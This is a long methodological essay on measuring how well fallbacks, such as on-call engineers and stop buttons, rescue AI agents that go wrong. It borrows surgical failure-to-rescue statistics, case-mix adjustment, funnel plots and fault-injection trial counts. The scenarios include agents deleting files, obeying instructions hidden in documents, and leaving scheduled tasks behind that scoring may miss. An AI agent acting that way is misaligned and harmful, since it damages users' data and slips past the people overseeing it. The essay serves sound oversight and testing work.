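| Status in late 2026 | Mainly a research tool | No longer in Medicare's hospital reporting programme | In Medicare's hospital reporting programme |

Medicare dropped PSI 04 starting with the results for July 2023 to June 2025, according to the Leapfrog Group's *IPPS FY25 Final Rule Analysis*. The new measure covers the same two years (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide*, 2026), and Medicare scheduled its results for public release in October 2026. The Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) lists the new measure for that release but neither of the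 older ones, and hospitals with fewer than 25 eligible cases receive no performance rating. The programme changes announced in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, do not affect the measure.

The differences in timing can decide whether a death counts. If a patient waits ten days in hospital for an operation, goes home and dies 25 days after surgery, the new measure counts the death. The original does not, because the patient died 35 days after admission, and neither does PSI 04, because the patient died at home.

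Silber's group set an upper age limit of 90 because older patients more often have do-not-resuscitate orders, which hospitals do not record consistently. AI evaluators need a label like the do-not-resuscitate order for cases in which nobody wanted a rescue, such as a run that engineers let fail to study it.

There is no neutral list of troubles for AI systems either. One evaluator might count only attempts to delete files, and another every action outside the agent's assignment. Evaluators should give their lists version numbers and calculate the rate under both a narrow and a broad version. They should also publish what surgical researchers call the precedence rate, the share of all harms that followed a recorded trouble. Readers will be more cautious about a failure-to-rescue rate if they know its list captures 51% of harms rather than 95%.

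### Rescues that nobody reports

Medicare can build its measures from a complete list of admissions because it has a payment record for each one. Much of what outsiders know about AI failures comes from incident databases and from issue trackers, the public lists where users report software faults. Both mainly collect things that went wrong. An engineer who stops an agent in time and restores the files has little reason to report the incident to either.

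Reporting bias occurs when the chance that a case enters a database depends on how the case ended. Suppose something goes wrong in 1,000 cases and 50 of them end in harm, a true failure-to-rescue rate of 5%. If people report half of the harmful cases but only 2% of those that ended safely, the database will contain 25 harmful cases and 19 safe ones. The failure-to-rescue rate calculated from it will be 57%.

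Perez found that about 80% of 1,213 recorded AI incidents involved no stop of any kind, but this figure, too, covers only incidents that somebody thought worth recording. Among all cases where something went wrong, the share without a stop could be much lower, because a stop that works tends to keep a case out of the database. Companies' published accounts of their own safety systems can have the opposite bias, because a company will probably choose the successful cases.

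Incident reports are useful for learning how rescues fail, for instance whether the alarm came late or reached the wrong person. To measure the failure rate, the evaluator should decide in advance which runs to count, such as every run in March, and have software log each problem and its outcome, so that successful rescues are counted even if nobody reports them. If only incident reports exist, it is better to publish the number of failures without a rate.

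### What the count rewards

Once a rate affects money or reputation, people have a reason to change which cases enter it. Hospitals that submit no data to Medicare's reporting programme lose a quarter of their annual payment increase. Failure-to-rescue rates are public, but the programme does not cut payments for high ones. In *Make the new CMS quality measure Thirty-Day Risk Standardized Death Rate*, Murphy advises hospital documentation staff to look for patients who meet the measure's exclusion rules and to document the grounds for exclusion. He presents this as the legitimate alternative to deleting awkward diagnoses, and it is legitimate if the grounds are real. Even so, two hospitals with identical care could have different rates because one documents exclusions more thoroughly.

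A developer can also choose its cases before a test begins. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated companies that tell an auditor what mix of tasks their AI system will face. The auditor tests the system on that mix and certifies it if it fails rarely enough. Systems whose true failure rate was too high were wrongly certified 0.2% of the time when the company described the mix honestly, and 45.7% of the time when it described an easier one. A large enough penalty for mismatches between the stated mix and actual use brought the rate back to almost 0.2%. The auditor therefore needs a record of the tasks the system actually received.

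Another incentive affects the decision to use a fallback at all. Suppose an AI system deteriorates and now fails on a share $p_1$ of its tasks. The operator can withdraw it and hand the tasks to a fallback, such as human staff, which fails on a smaller share $p_f$ but costs an extra $f$ per task. Here $f$ is a fraction of the harm from one failure, so if a failure costs $100 and the staff cost $20 per task, $f$ is 0.2. Over $T$ tasks, withdrawal prevents $(p_1 - p_f)T$ failures and costs $fT$, so

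$$\text{change in total loss} = \bigl(f - (p_1 - p_f)\bigr)T$$

Withdrawal makes things worse overall whenever $f$ is larger than $p_1 - p_f$. Yet a regulator who counts only failures will see the count fall no matter how much is lost by using the fallback. deVadoss proves that any measure that counts only failures ranks withdrawal at least as high as keeping the system running.

With $p_1$ at 20% and $p_f$ at 1%, withdrawing the system for 1,000 tasks costs $20,000 in staff time and prevents 190 failures. At $100 per failure, that avoids $19,000 of harm. If each failure cost $1,000, it would avoid $190,000 of harm for the same staff cost.

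deVadoss also simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each, in which the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through. A monitor noticed the change after 55 tasks on average and switched to the fallback. Failures per stream fell from 219.9 to 40.6. With $f$ at 0.15, the total loss was 37.7 lower than without the switch, measured in units of one failure. With $f$ at 0.20, it was 9.5 higher, although the number of failures was the same in both cases. When the failure rate rose only to 8%, switching stopped being worthwhile at a cost of about 0.07.

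deVadoss calls the result elementary, and the data are entirely synthetic, so they cannot show how often regulators make this mistake. The model also treats every failure as equally harmful. When a failure could kill someone, $f$ is tiny and withdrawal is nearly always right. The problem arises mainly with frequent, minor failures and an expensive fallback, as when a customer-service agent makes small errors and the alternative is a long queue for a human.

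The failure-to-rescue rate also leaves out the burdens and harms of the rescues themselves. It can improve when an operator has more small, easily rescued troubles, since each one enlarges the denominator. Ou and colleagues recommend publishing complication and death rates next to it, because a cardiac arrest may reflect poor care beforehand even if the staff respond well. For an AI system, the evaluator should report the trouble rate, total harms, how often the fallback acted, how long it stayed in control, how much staff time it took, how much delay it caused, and any harm it did itself.

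## Adjusting for how hard the cases are

Even with a complete list of troubles, an evaluator cannot fairly compare two fallbacks if one of them faced harder cases. Suppose each faced 1,000 troubles, some easy, with several minutes to act, and others hard, with only a few seconds.

| | Fallback A | Fallback B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy troubles | 900 | 200 |
| Failed rescues among them | 9 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
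| Hard troubles | 100 | 800 |
| Failed rescues among them | 30 (30%) | 160 (20%) |
| Overall failure-to-rescue rate | 3.9% | 16.1% |

B does better on both easy and hard cases, yet its overall failure rate is four times as high as A's because 80% of its cases were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A company that chose A for its low overall rate could expect more failed rescues than with B, whatever mix of cases it faced. Methods that remove the effect of differences in case difficulty from a comparison are called case-mix adjustment.

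### Putting both fallbacks on the same mix

The table already shows the simplest method, which is to sort cases into strata (groups of similar difficulty) and compare the fallbacks within each. That is enough when there are only two strata, but most readers will want a single number when there are twenty.

Direct standardisation produces one by applying each fallback's own failure rates to a shared mix of cases. Together, A and B faced 1,100 easy troubles and 900 hard ones, a mix of 55% and 45%:

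$$A: \; 0.55 \times 1\% + 0.45 \times 30\% \approx 14.1\%$$

$$B: \; 0.55 \times 0.5\% + 0.45 \times 20\% \approx 9.3\%$$

The size of the gap depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. If 90% were easy, the rates would be 3.9% and about 2.5%. A buyer should therefore use the mix it expects in its own operations.

The method can mislead when a stratum is empty. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives the example of two hospitals, one of which admits no children. In the first hospital, 20% of children, 10% of adults and 20% of elderly patients die. In the second, 12% of adults and 24% of elderly patients die, so its death rate is 20% higher in both groups that the hospitals share. On a national mix of 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly patients, the first hospital's standardised death rate is 15% and the second's is 12%, because children add nothing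 to the second hospital's rate. Rescaling the remaining weights raises the second hospital's rate to 16%, which ranks the two correctly but still understates the difference. A fallback controller that has never faced a sensor failure would get the same undeserved advantage.

### Observed over expected

Indirect standardisation avoids empty strata by taking failure rates from the pooled data and calculating how many failures each fallback would have had at those rates. A and B combined failed in 10 of 1,100 easy cases (0.9%) and 190 of 900 hard ones (21.1%). At those rates, A would have had 29.3 failures and B 170.7. A actually had 39, a ratio of observed to expected failures of 1.33, and B had 161, a ratio of 0.94. Multiplying each ratio by the overall failure rate of 10% gives adjusted rates of 13.3% for A and 9.4% for B.

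Each ratio compares a fallback with the average on that fallback's own cases, so two ratios are not strictly comparable. Suppose fallback C has A's failure rates, 1% and 30%, but B's cases. It would have 242 failures against the 170.7 expected for those cases, a ratio of 1.42. C would look worse than A even though they perform identically on every type of case.

In *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013) measured how large this error can get, using records of 7,243 very premature babies at 11 British neonatal units. They applied the death risks estimated from one unit to the babies of another, so that the two units performed identically by construction. Among the three units that offered the most intensive care, and so treated similar babies, one unit's ratio was always between 0.92 and 1.00 times another's.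 Between units offering different levels of care, one unit's ratio was up to 1.68 times the other's. The largest discrepancies came from a unit with only 11 deaths and may be overestimates, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

The error is often small in practice. When Nicholl and colleagues compared 146 English hospitals, observed-to-expected ratios closely matched the results of a direct method they had designed to avoid the problem. The ratios are more likely to be misleading when two fallbacks handle completely different work, such as one for motorways and one for city streets.

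### Models for many kinds of difficulty

Real cases differ in more ways than easy and hard. The English hospital data had over 5,000 combinations of age, diagnosis and other factors, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. Analysts usually handle this with a logistic regression, which estimates each patient's risk from all the factors together. A multilevel version adds an effect for each hospital:

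$$\ln\frac{p_{hj}}{1-p_{hj}} = \alpha_h + \beta_1 x_{1,hj} + \beta_2 x_{2,hj} + \dots \qquad \alpha_h \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $p_{hj}$ is the chance that patient $j$ at hospital $h$ dies. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of death, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The $x$ terms are covariates, which are known facts about the patient such as age or type of complication, and each $\beta$ is the weight of one covariate. The hospital effect $\alpha_h$ is the part of the log-odds of death that the covariates don't explain. The last part of the formula is the assumption that hospital effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To compare fallbacks, an evaluator would treat each fallback as a hospital and each trouble as a patient.

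Nicholl and colleagues also use such a model, without the hospital effects, to make direct standardisation workable. They estimate every patient's risk, sort all patients into about ten risk groups with roughly equal numbers of deaths, and standardise across those groups, which leaves few hospitals with an empty group. Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under this method.

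### Shrinkage

A fallback that has faced ten troubles and failed in three has a failure rate of 30%, but so few cases say little about its true rate. The bell-curve assumption makes the model pull such estimates towards the average, and the pull is strongest where data are scarce. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{own rate} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{average rate}$$

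where $n$ is the number of troubles and $k$ is larger when fallbacks generally differ little from one another. With an average rate of 10% and $k = 40$, the estimate for the fallback with ten troubles falls from 30% to 14%. One with 300 failures in 1,000 troubles stays at about 29%.

Shrinking estimates towards the average usually makes them more accurate, but it can hide a bad performer. Medicare used the multilevel model above to publish hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 such cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had treated 79 or fewer. The model put nearly every small hospital close to the national average. No single small hospital had enough data to contradict that estimate, but small hospitals as a group had a death rate clearly above average.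 The researchers recommend shrinking each hospital's estimate towards the average for hospitals of similar size.

Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) defend shrinkage in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a review commissioned for Medicare. They argue that small hospitals' raw rates vary mostly by chance, so a method that reports less variation is working as intended. But they too recommended, as a top priority, that Medicare consider shrinking rates toward different targets for different types of hospital. A company with dozens of rarely used fallbacks can run the check George and colleagues ran, by adding up the failures the model predicts for all of them and comparing the total with the number that occurred.

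AI evaluators already use models of this kind for ordinary tests. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) mentions item response theory, a method from psychological testing that can estimate each question's difficulty alongside each system's ability. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to make scores more stable on tasks with few questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends multilevel models because test results are nested, with answers grouped by question and questions by task. Troubles have the same nested structure, so evaluators could adapt these tools.

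### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows which units differ from the average by more than chance would explain. Each unit is a dot, with its expected number of failures on the horizontal axis and its observed-to-expected ratio on the vertical one. Limits above and below the average narrow as expected failures increase, which gives the plot its shape. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* gives a version in which 95% limits for the logarithm of the ratio are approximately

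$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{1}{E}}$$

where $E$ is the expected number of failures and $\tau^2$ allows for ordinary differences between units. With $\tau^2$ at zero, A's limits are 0.70 and 1.44, and B's are 0.86 and 1.16. Their ratios of 1.33 and 0.94 both fall inside, so the plot would flag neither fallback. It compares each one with the average and can miss a difference between the two.

If many dots fall outside the limits, analysts can raise $\tau^2$ until most are back inside. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats this as a last resort, because many outliers often mean that the model lacks an important covariate, and it is better to look for that first.

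A dot inside the limits does not prove that a unit is average either. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. They plotted one dot per unit per year, and only 12 of the 877 dots fell outside the widest limits. They then took the 671 dots inside the narrowest limits and tested whether those units still differed.

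Even units inside the narrow limits differed in their odds of death. The researchers measured this with the median odds ratio, which compares two identical patients in two randomly chosen units and divides the higher odds of death by the lower. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between units. The ratio was about 1.13 for units inside the narrow limits and 1.21 for all units. Some units were near the top of the funnel year after year without crossing the outer line. An evaluator who checks a fallback once a year could miss a persistent weakness in the same way.

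### The Swiss hospitals

In *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) applied most of these methods to failure to rescue itself. Among 2,432,050 Swiss patients who had surgery between 2019 and 2023, they found 41,506 with a serious complication, using a Swiss version of PSI 04, the short American list. Of those, 7,310 (17.6%) died in hospital.

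To compare hospitals, they kept the 61 that had at least 100 such patients. These hospitals treated 39,360 of the patients and had a failure-to-rescue rate of 18.1%. The main model adjusted for:

- age, sex and private insurance;
- other illnesses;
- the type of complication;
- emergency admission, and transfer from another hospital before surgery;
- the broad category of disease and the type of operation;
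- the calendar year.

After adjustment, hospitals accounted for 3.4% of the variance in deaths, and differences between patients and unmeasured factors accounted for the rest. But the odds of death at the worst hospital were still 3.1 times those at the best. For a patient with an 18% risk of death at an average hospital, the risk would be about 11% at the best hospital and 28% at the worst. A rough calculation from the published variance gives a median odds ratio of about 1.37, so two hospitals picked at random would often differ noticeably.

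The researchers attributed 1,045 deaths, 14.7% of those at the 61 hospitals, to worse-than-average performance. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of these excess deaths. The count depends on the benchmark. Comparing hospitals with the best ones would give more excess deaths, and some hospitals will always be worse than average.

It was much harder to say which hospitals were good or bad. Based on confidence intervals from the main model, 5 were better than expected, 42 were as expected and 14 were worse. On a funnel plot, the numbers were 14, 30 and 17. Schwappach and colleagues also tried a plain logistic model with no hospital effect, and another multilevel model that included each hospital's type and volume of surgery. Only 32 of the 61 hospitals fell into the same category under all three models. Anyone who publishes a ranking of fallbacks should therefore show how it changes under other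 reasonable models.

### Hospital or patient?

Silber has argued since 1992 that failure to rescue reflects the hospital more than the patient. The Swiss results can be read as supporting or contradicting this.

On the institutional reading, something about the hospitals probably caused much of the threefold difference in odds that remained after the researchers had accounted for many patient characteristics. In an earlier American analysis of 1,945,802 Medicare patients who had one of six high-risk operations between 2007 and 2010, failure-to-rescue rates varied up to 11-fold between hospitals with very high and very low mortality. Teaching status, more nurses per patient and more than 20 intensive-care beds were associated with better rescue. Together, the measured hospital and patient characteristics accounted for 12% of the variation between hospitals for surgery on the arteries of the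 leg and 57% for removal of the gullet. The analysts suggested that much of the rest may come from factors such as hospitals' culture and attitude to safety.

German liver surgery also supports this reading. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* (Krautz, Gall and colleagues, 2020) compared hospitals that performed at most 10 liver resections a year with those that performed more than 100. After major resections, the failure-to-rescue rate was 30.3% at the small hospitals and 24.3% at the large ones. Adjusting for how hard the cases were widened the gap, to 29.4% and 21.4%, partly because the large hospitals performed more of the most extensive operations. Adjustment should have narrowed the gap if the small hospitals had simply had sicker patients.

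The 3.4% figure is the first piece of evidence for the explanation based on patients. In the Swiss model, patients over 85 had six times the odds of death of the youngest group, and patients with shock or cardiac arrest had nearly six times the odds of those with a blood clot. Either difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst hospitals. *Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection* cites several other studies in which patients' characteristics affected whether they survived a complication. The variation that the American analysis left unexplained could be due to severity of illness that billing records do not capture just as easily as to culture.

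Swiss hospitals that received more patients by transfer had worse results than the model predicted (a correlation of 0.52), even though the model already adjusted for whether each patient had been transferred. These hospitals may also receive patients who are sicker in ways the records miss. Leaving out transferred patients lowered some hospitals' rates substantially but barely changed the ranking, so Schwappach and colleagues suspect that frequent transfers may be a sign of strained staff or difficult coordination. They also acknowledge that the data mix differences in patients, record-keeping and care, and that "there is no reliable way to disentangle them".

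The two readings partly answer different questions. A patient's age and complication predict whether that patient will die better than the hospital does. But a person choosing between hospitals cannot change either of those, and for that choice a difference between 11% and 28% is large. The data fit a modest version of Silber's claim, that hospitals affect rescue substantially. Testing the stronger version, that hospitals matter more for rescue than for complications, would require the same calculation for complications at the same hospitals.

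They do weaken the developers' argument that patients who all have a complication are fairly alike. Sixfold differences in odds among such patients make that unsafe to assume in surgery, and there is no reason to think AI systems are more alike once something has gone wrong.

### What to adjust for in AI systems

There is no standard list of covariates for AI fallbacks. These six would be a reasonable start:

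| Covariate | What to record at the start of trouble |
|---|---|
| Time budget | How long rescue will remain possible |
| Severity | How much is at stake, such as 10 files or 10,000 |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action, as with a draft but not a sent payment |
| Type of fault | Sensor failure, wrong instruction, network outage, intruder and so on |
| Operator load | How many other systems and alarms the operator was handling |
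| Capability of the system | Model version, speed of action and access rights |

The time available to intervene probably matters most, and evaluators can often only estimate it. Reviewers who know that a case ended badly may judge that it was hopeless, which would excuse the failure. They should rate difficulty from the part of the log before the fallback acted, without seeing the outcome.

The adjustment needs to include the agent's capability as a separate factor, because a faster agent with wider access can do more damage in the same amount of time. A stop button that works well on a slow agent may work badly on its more capable successor, and the worse result would reflect the change in the agent more than the quality of the button.

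With only 40 troubles, a model with all six covariates would mostly fit noise. Schwappach and colleagues had data on thousands of deaths and still gave a type of operation its own term only if at least 50 of its patients had died. An evaluator with few cases could group them into two or three strata by time budget and reversibility, and describe the other differences in words.

### What not to adjust for

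An evaluator should not adjust for anything the fallback's designer controls, because that can remove the difference the evaluation is meant to find. Suppose fallbacks D and E each face 100 equally difficult problems. D's monitor is slow and raises the alarm late in 80 cases, while E's is late in 20. Both fallbacks fail 40% of the time after a late alarm and 5% of the time after an early one, so D fails 33 times and E fails 12 times. Adjusting for alarm timing would make the two look equally reliable.

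D therefore fails 33 times and E 12 times. The evaluator should adjust for the time available from the start of trouble, which here is the same for both. Adjusting for the time left when the alarm sounded would give both a failure rate of 22.5% on the pooled mix and hide the extra failures that came from D's late alarms.

Ash and colleagues similarly recommend that a hospital's expected number of deaths depend only on its patients, not on the hospital's own characteristics. They allow those characteristics to be used only to estimate the effects of patient factors without distortion and to set the target for shrinkage. They are especially wary of adjusting for the number of procedures a hospital performs, because practice may improve care and the adjustment could hide part of the benefit of going to an experienced hospital.

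*Hospital Teaching Status and Patients' Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery* (van Groningen, Eddes and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch study, shows how much such a choice can matter. Patients at teaching hospitals had more serious complications than those at general hospitals. Once a complication had occurred, their odds of death were 0.78 times as high, which was not quite a statistically significant difference. After the researchers also adjusted for hospital volume, the figure was about 0.63 and clearly significant. The second figure is useful for research into the effect of teaching because it compares hospitals with similar volumes. The first is more relevant to a patient choosing a hospital, who can't separate the hospital from its volume.

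Under this rule, whether to adjust for operator load depends on what caused it. If a regional power cut sets off alarms everywhere, the resulting load is a fair covariate. If a company assigns one engineer to 50 agents to save money, the load is part of its fallback, and adjusting for it would remove the effect of understaffing from the company's failure-to-rescue rate. Two companies using the same stop button could therefore have different rates even if both are measured correctly.

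### When a better main system makes the fallback look worse

Improving the main system also changes the mix of cases. Suppose the agent that fallback A monitors gets an update that prevents 810 of its 900 easy cases but none of the hard ones. The fallback still fails in 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Easy troubles | 900 | 90 |
| Hard troubles | 100 | 100 |
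| Harms | 39 | about 31 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The failure-to-rescue rate quadruples even though the system causes fewer harms. If these troubles occurred in 20,000 runs, the trouble rate falls from 5% to just under 1%. A manager who saw only the failure-to-rescue rate might cancel a good update.

This may also explain why some hospitals have few complications but poor rescue. If good prevention mostly stops mild complications, the patients who still have complications are sicker, and the failure-to-rescue rate would rise even if the staff were no less skilled.

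Direct standardisation handles the example correctly. On the earlier mix of 55% easy and 45% hard cases, A scores 14.1% both before and after the update. But A's observed-to-expected ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.41, because the ratio weights the strata by A's own cases.

Standardisation works here only because the two strata capture all the differences in difficulty. In practice, the update might also prevent the milder hard cases, so that A's failure rate on the remaining hard cases rises from 30% to 40%. The evaluator cannot tell from the log alone whether those cases are harder or the fallback has got worse, but can replay a saved set of cases from before the update and see whether the fallback still rescues as many of them.

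## Testing a fallback on purpose

Serious problems are usually too rare for an evaluator to wait for enough cases. Instead, the evaluator can create them deliberately, somewhere a failed rescue hurts nobody, and count how often the fallback prevents the harm. The evaluator can also choose the mix of easy and hard cases and repeat the same case many times.

### A test protocol

Take the agent that tidies a company's shared folders and the engineer who can suspend its account. A test of that fallback could have six steps:

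1. List the troubles. The evaluator draws them from past incidents, near misses and a review of the agent's permissions. They might include deleting the wrong folder or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Each trouble goes into a stratum, such as "reversible, ten minutes to act", with an estimate of how often it will occur in real use.
2. Fix the harm and the clock. The evaluator writes down the harm (permanent loss of any file) and the follow-up period before the first run.
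3. Create the trouble in an isolated copy of the folders, and check the log to confirm that it began.
4. Let the fallback act with the alarms, permissions and staffing of an ordinary day. If someone tells the engineer to expect an alarm, the trial no longer tests whether the engineer would notice one.
5. Score the end state by comparing the files with a copy saved before the run.
6. Report the trials and failures in each stratum, along with any wrongful activations.

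The third step needs care because attempts to plant a fault sometimes fail. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which several AI agents share a task. They planted faults successfully in 99% of attempts and repeated the rest. An evaluator who doesn't check that each fault was planted would count runs in which nothing went wrong as rescues.

Scoring the end state also avoids counting a corrected error as a completed task. When Jia and colleagues planted errors in the agents' use of tools, the agents corrected the immediate error every time they responded to it, yet in some setups just over 61% of those tasks ended in success. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used a program to score agents that book flights or process orders. For a flight, the program looks up the reservation and checks the passenger's name and the booking status, whatever the agent reported.

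The scoring must also catch every failure and raise no false alarms. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets this condition for any statistical claim about reliability. The condition is hard to guarantee for an AI agent because the agent may leave scheduled tasks behind.

### Four ways to create trouble

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error into a running system. The main reason for using it is that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). Jia and colleagues planted 15 types of fault in three ways: changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its output before it reached another agent or a tool, and duplicating or misdirecting messages. Gupta's injector sits between an agent and its tools and, at its medium setting, tampers with about 17.5% of tool calls,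 for example by returning a timeout or incomplete data.

Gupta reported recoveries as a share of faults encountered, which has the same form as a rescue rate. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (a 19% failure rate), and agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (a 33% failure rate). The gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Recovery here means carrying on with the task, not avoiding harm. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are long out of date, so the figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current agents.

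An evaluator can inject only the faults that someone thought of, and an injected fault may be more abrupt than a natural one. Still, injection can reveal weaknesses that the designers deny. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

An evaluator can load the saved state of a run that went wrong and let the fallback respond, which avoids having to invent a fault. The evaluator can repeat a hard case hundreds of times, but only if somebody noticed and saved it. The saved state also omits much of the outside world, such as a customer who has already received a wrong email. If another model produced the saved run, the model under test may behave differently than it would after its own mistakes.

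Unannounced drills test the people as well as the software. A company can stage a harmless version of a runaway agent at three in the morning and see whether the on-call engineer wakes up, finds the right dashboard and still has permission to suspend the account. Drills are expensive, so companies will run few of them, and staff who have been through several may start to assume that every alarm is a drill. Drills also can't safely reproduce the most dangerous failures.

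Waiting for real demands avoids having to simulate them. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a guide to calculating safety-system reliability, treats real demands as a form of testing, alongside automatic self-tests and functional tests. But real demands can be rare. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, classes a protective system as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. At one demand a year each, 100 identical installations would take three years to produce 300 demands.

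A long record in one setting may also be weak evidence of reliability in another. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode in which its critical function routinely fails. A particular combination of inputs turns this mode on, and that combination would normally be absent from the operating history. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail despite its excellent record.

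A sensible programme combines these methods. It uses fault injection and saved states to run many trials, and a few drills to test the human steps. It then checks whether the results predicted how the fallback performed when it was actually needed.

### Did the fallback make the difference?

Suppose an evaluator restarts the file agent from 200 saved states, each recorded just after something went wrong. With the engineer on call, 30 runs end in lost files, so the failure-to-rescue rate is 15%. Some of the other 170 runs might have ended safely without the engineer.

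To find out, the evaluator runs the same 200 states in simulation without the fallback. If 120 of those runs end in lost files, the fallback prevented about three quarters of the losses. If only 35 do, the fallback did very little, and the 15% rate is low mostly because the problems were mild.

Matching the runs by starting state gives more detail:

| | Files lost with the fallback | No loss with the fallback |
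|---|---|---|
| Files lost without the fallback | 25 | 95 |
| No loss without the fallback | 5 | 75 |

In five states, files disappeared only when the fallback was available. Suspending the account may have interrupted a file transfer. The losses could also be due to chance, so the evaluator should run each state several times with and without the fallback before concluding that the fallback caused them.

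Another useful comparison is between runs with and without the fault. Runs without it show how often the agent causes harm anyway and how often the fallback interrupts harmless work. Jia and colleagues build this comparison into their robustness score:

$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{\text{tasks completed despite the fault}}{\text{tasks completed without the fault}}$$

Under one planning fault, a system that passes work down a fixed line of agents scored as low as 44%. A system in which one agent judges the others' work and sends it back for correction scored above 89%. But the two systems did different kinds of tasks, so the design may not explain all of the gap.

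The score counts some ordinary failures as effects of the fault when the comparison uses only one run per task, as it did here. Gupta's travel-booking agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs without faults, but in both of two runs only 75% of the time. So about 14% of the tasks completed once would fail on a second attempt even without a fault. Repeating the fault-free runs fixes the problem.

Tools for such comparisons are still basic. The one described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching logs of runs with and without a fault, but users have to compare the logs by hand.

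### How many trials are enough?

If a fallback fails with probability $q$ and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of $N$ trials is $(1-q)^N$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a fallback works in ten out of ten trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26% at 95% confidence, because a fallback that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails.

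After $N$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about $3/N$, an approximation known as the rule of three. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the general form, $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/N$.

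These numbers apply to each stratum separately. If a fallback succeeds in all 300 trials but only 20 of them were hard, the upper bound on its failure rate in hard cases is still 14%. Many AI fallbacks probably fail often enough that nobody needs to prove a rate below 1%. Measuring a failure rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 trials.

Trials that share a task also count for less than they appear to. If each task has $m$ trials and the correlation between outcomes on the same task is $\rho$, a common approximation is

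$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 trials, 15 on each of 20 tasks, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective sample size is 79, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures is 3.7% instead of 1%. If all trials on a task had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 20 trials, and the bound would be 14%. When no trial fails, the evaluator cannot estimate $\rho$ from the data, so adding new tasks is safer than repeating old ones. Gupta's 1,280 runs, for example, used only 20 tasks.

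### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For protective devices that seldom have to act, each level covers a range of average probabilities of failure on demand. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation from an industry group called The 61508 Association, lists these ranges. Ladkin and Littlewood give the number of trials needed to show that software fails no more often than each level allows.

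| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 | 460 ÷ 10 = 46 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Ten successful shutdowns in a row would therefore not establish even the lowest level. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than 0.1% of demands.

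They also list the standard's assumptions about such tests. The mix of test cases must match the mix in real use, the trials must be independent, and the testers must detect every failure. There must be more than 100 trials and no failures. An AI evaluator will find the first two hardest to meet. Reactor engineers know most of the events that should trigger a shutdown, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways an office agent can go wrong.

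For hardware, the standard uses an average over time because a device can break unnoticed between tests. If hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ per hour and engineers test every $T$ hours, a fault stays hidden for $T/2$ hours on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about $\lambda T/2$. In the Association's example, one valve assembly develops 2.1 hidden faults per million hours and is tested yearly, so it would be out of action about 0.9% of the time.

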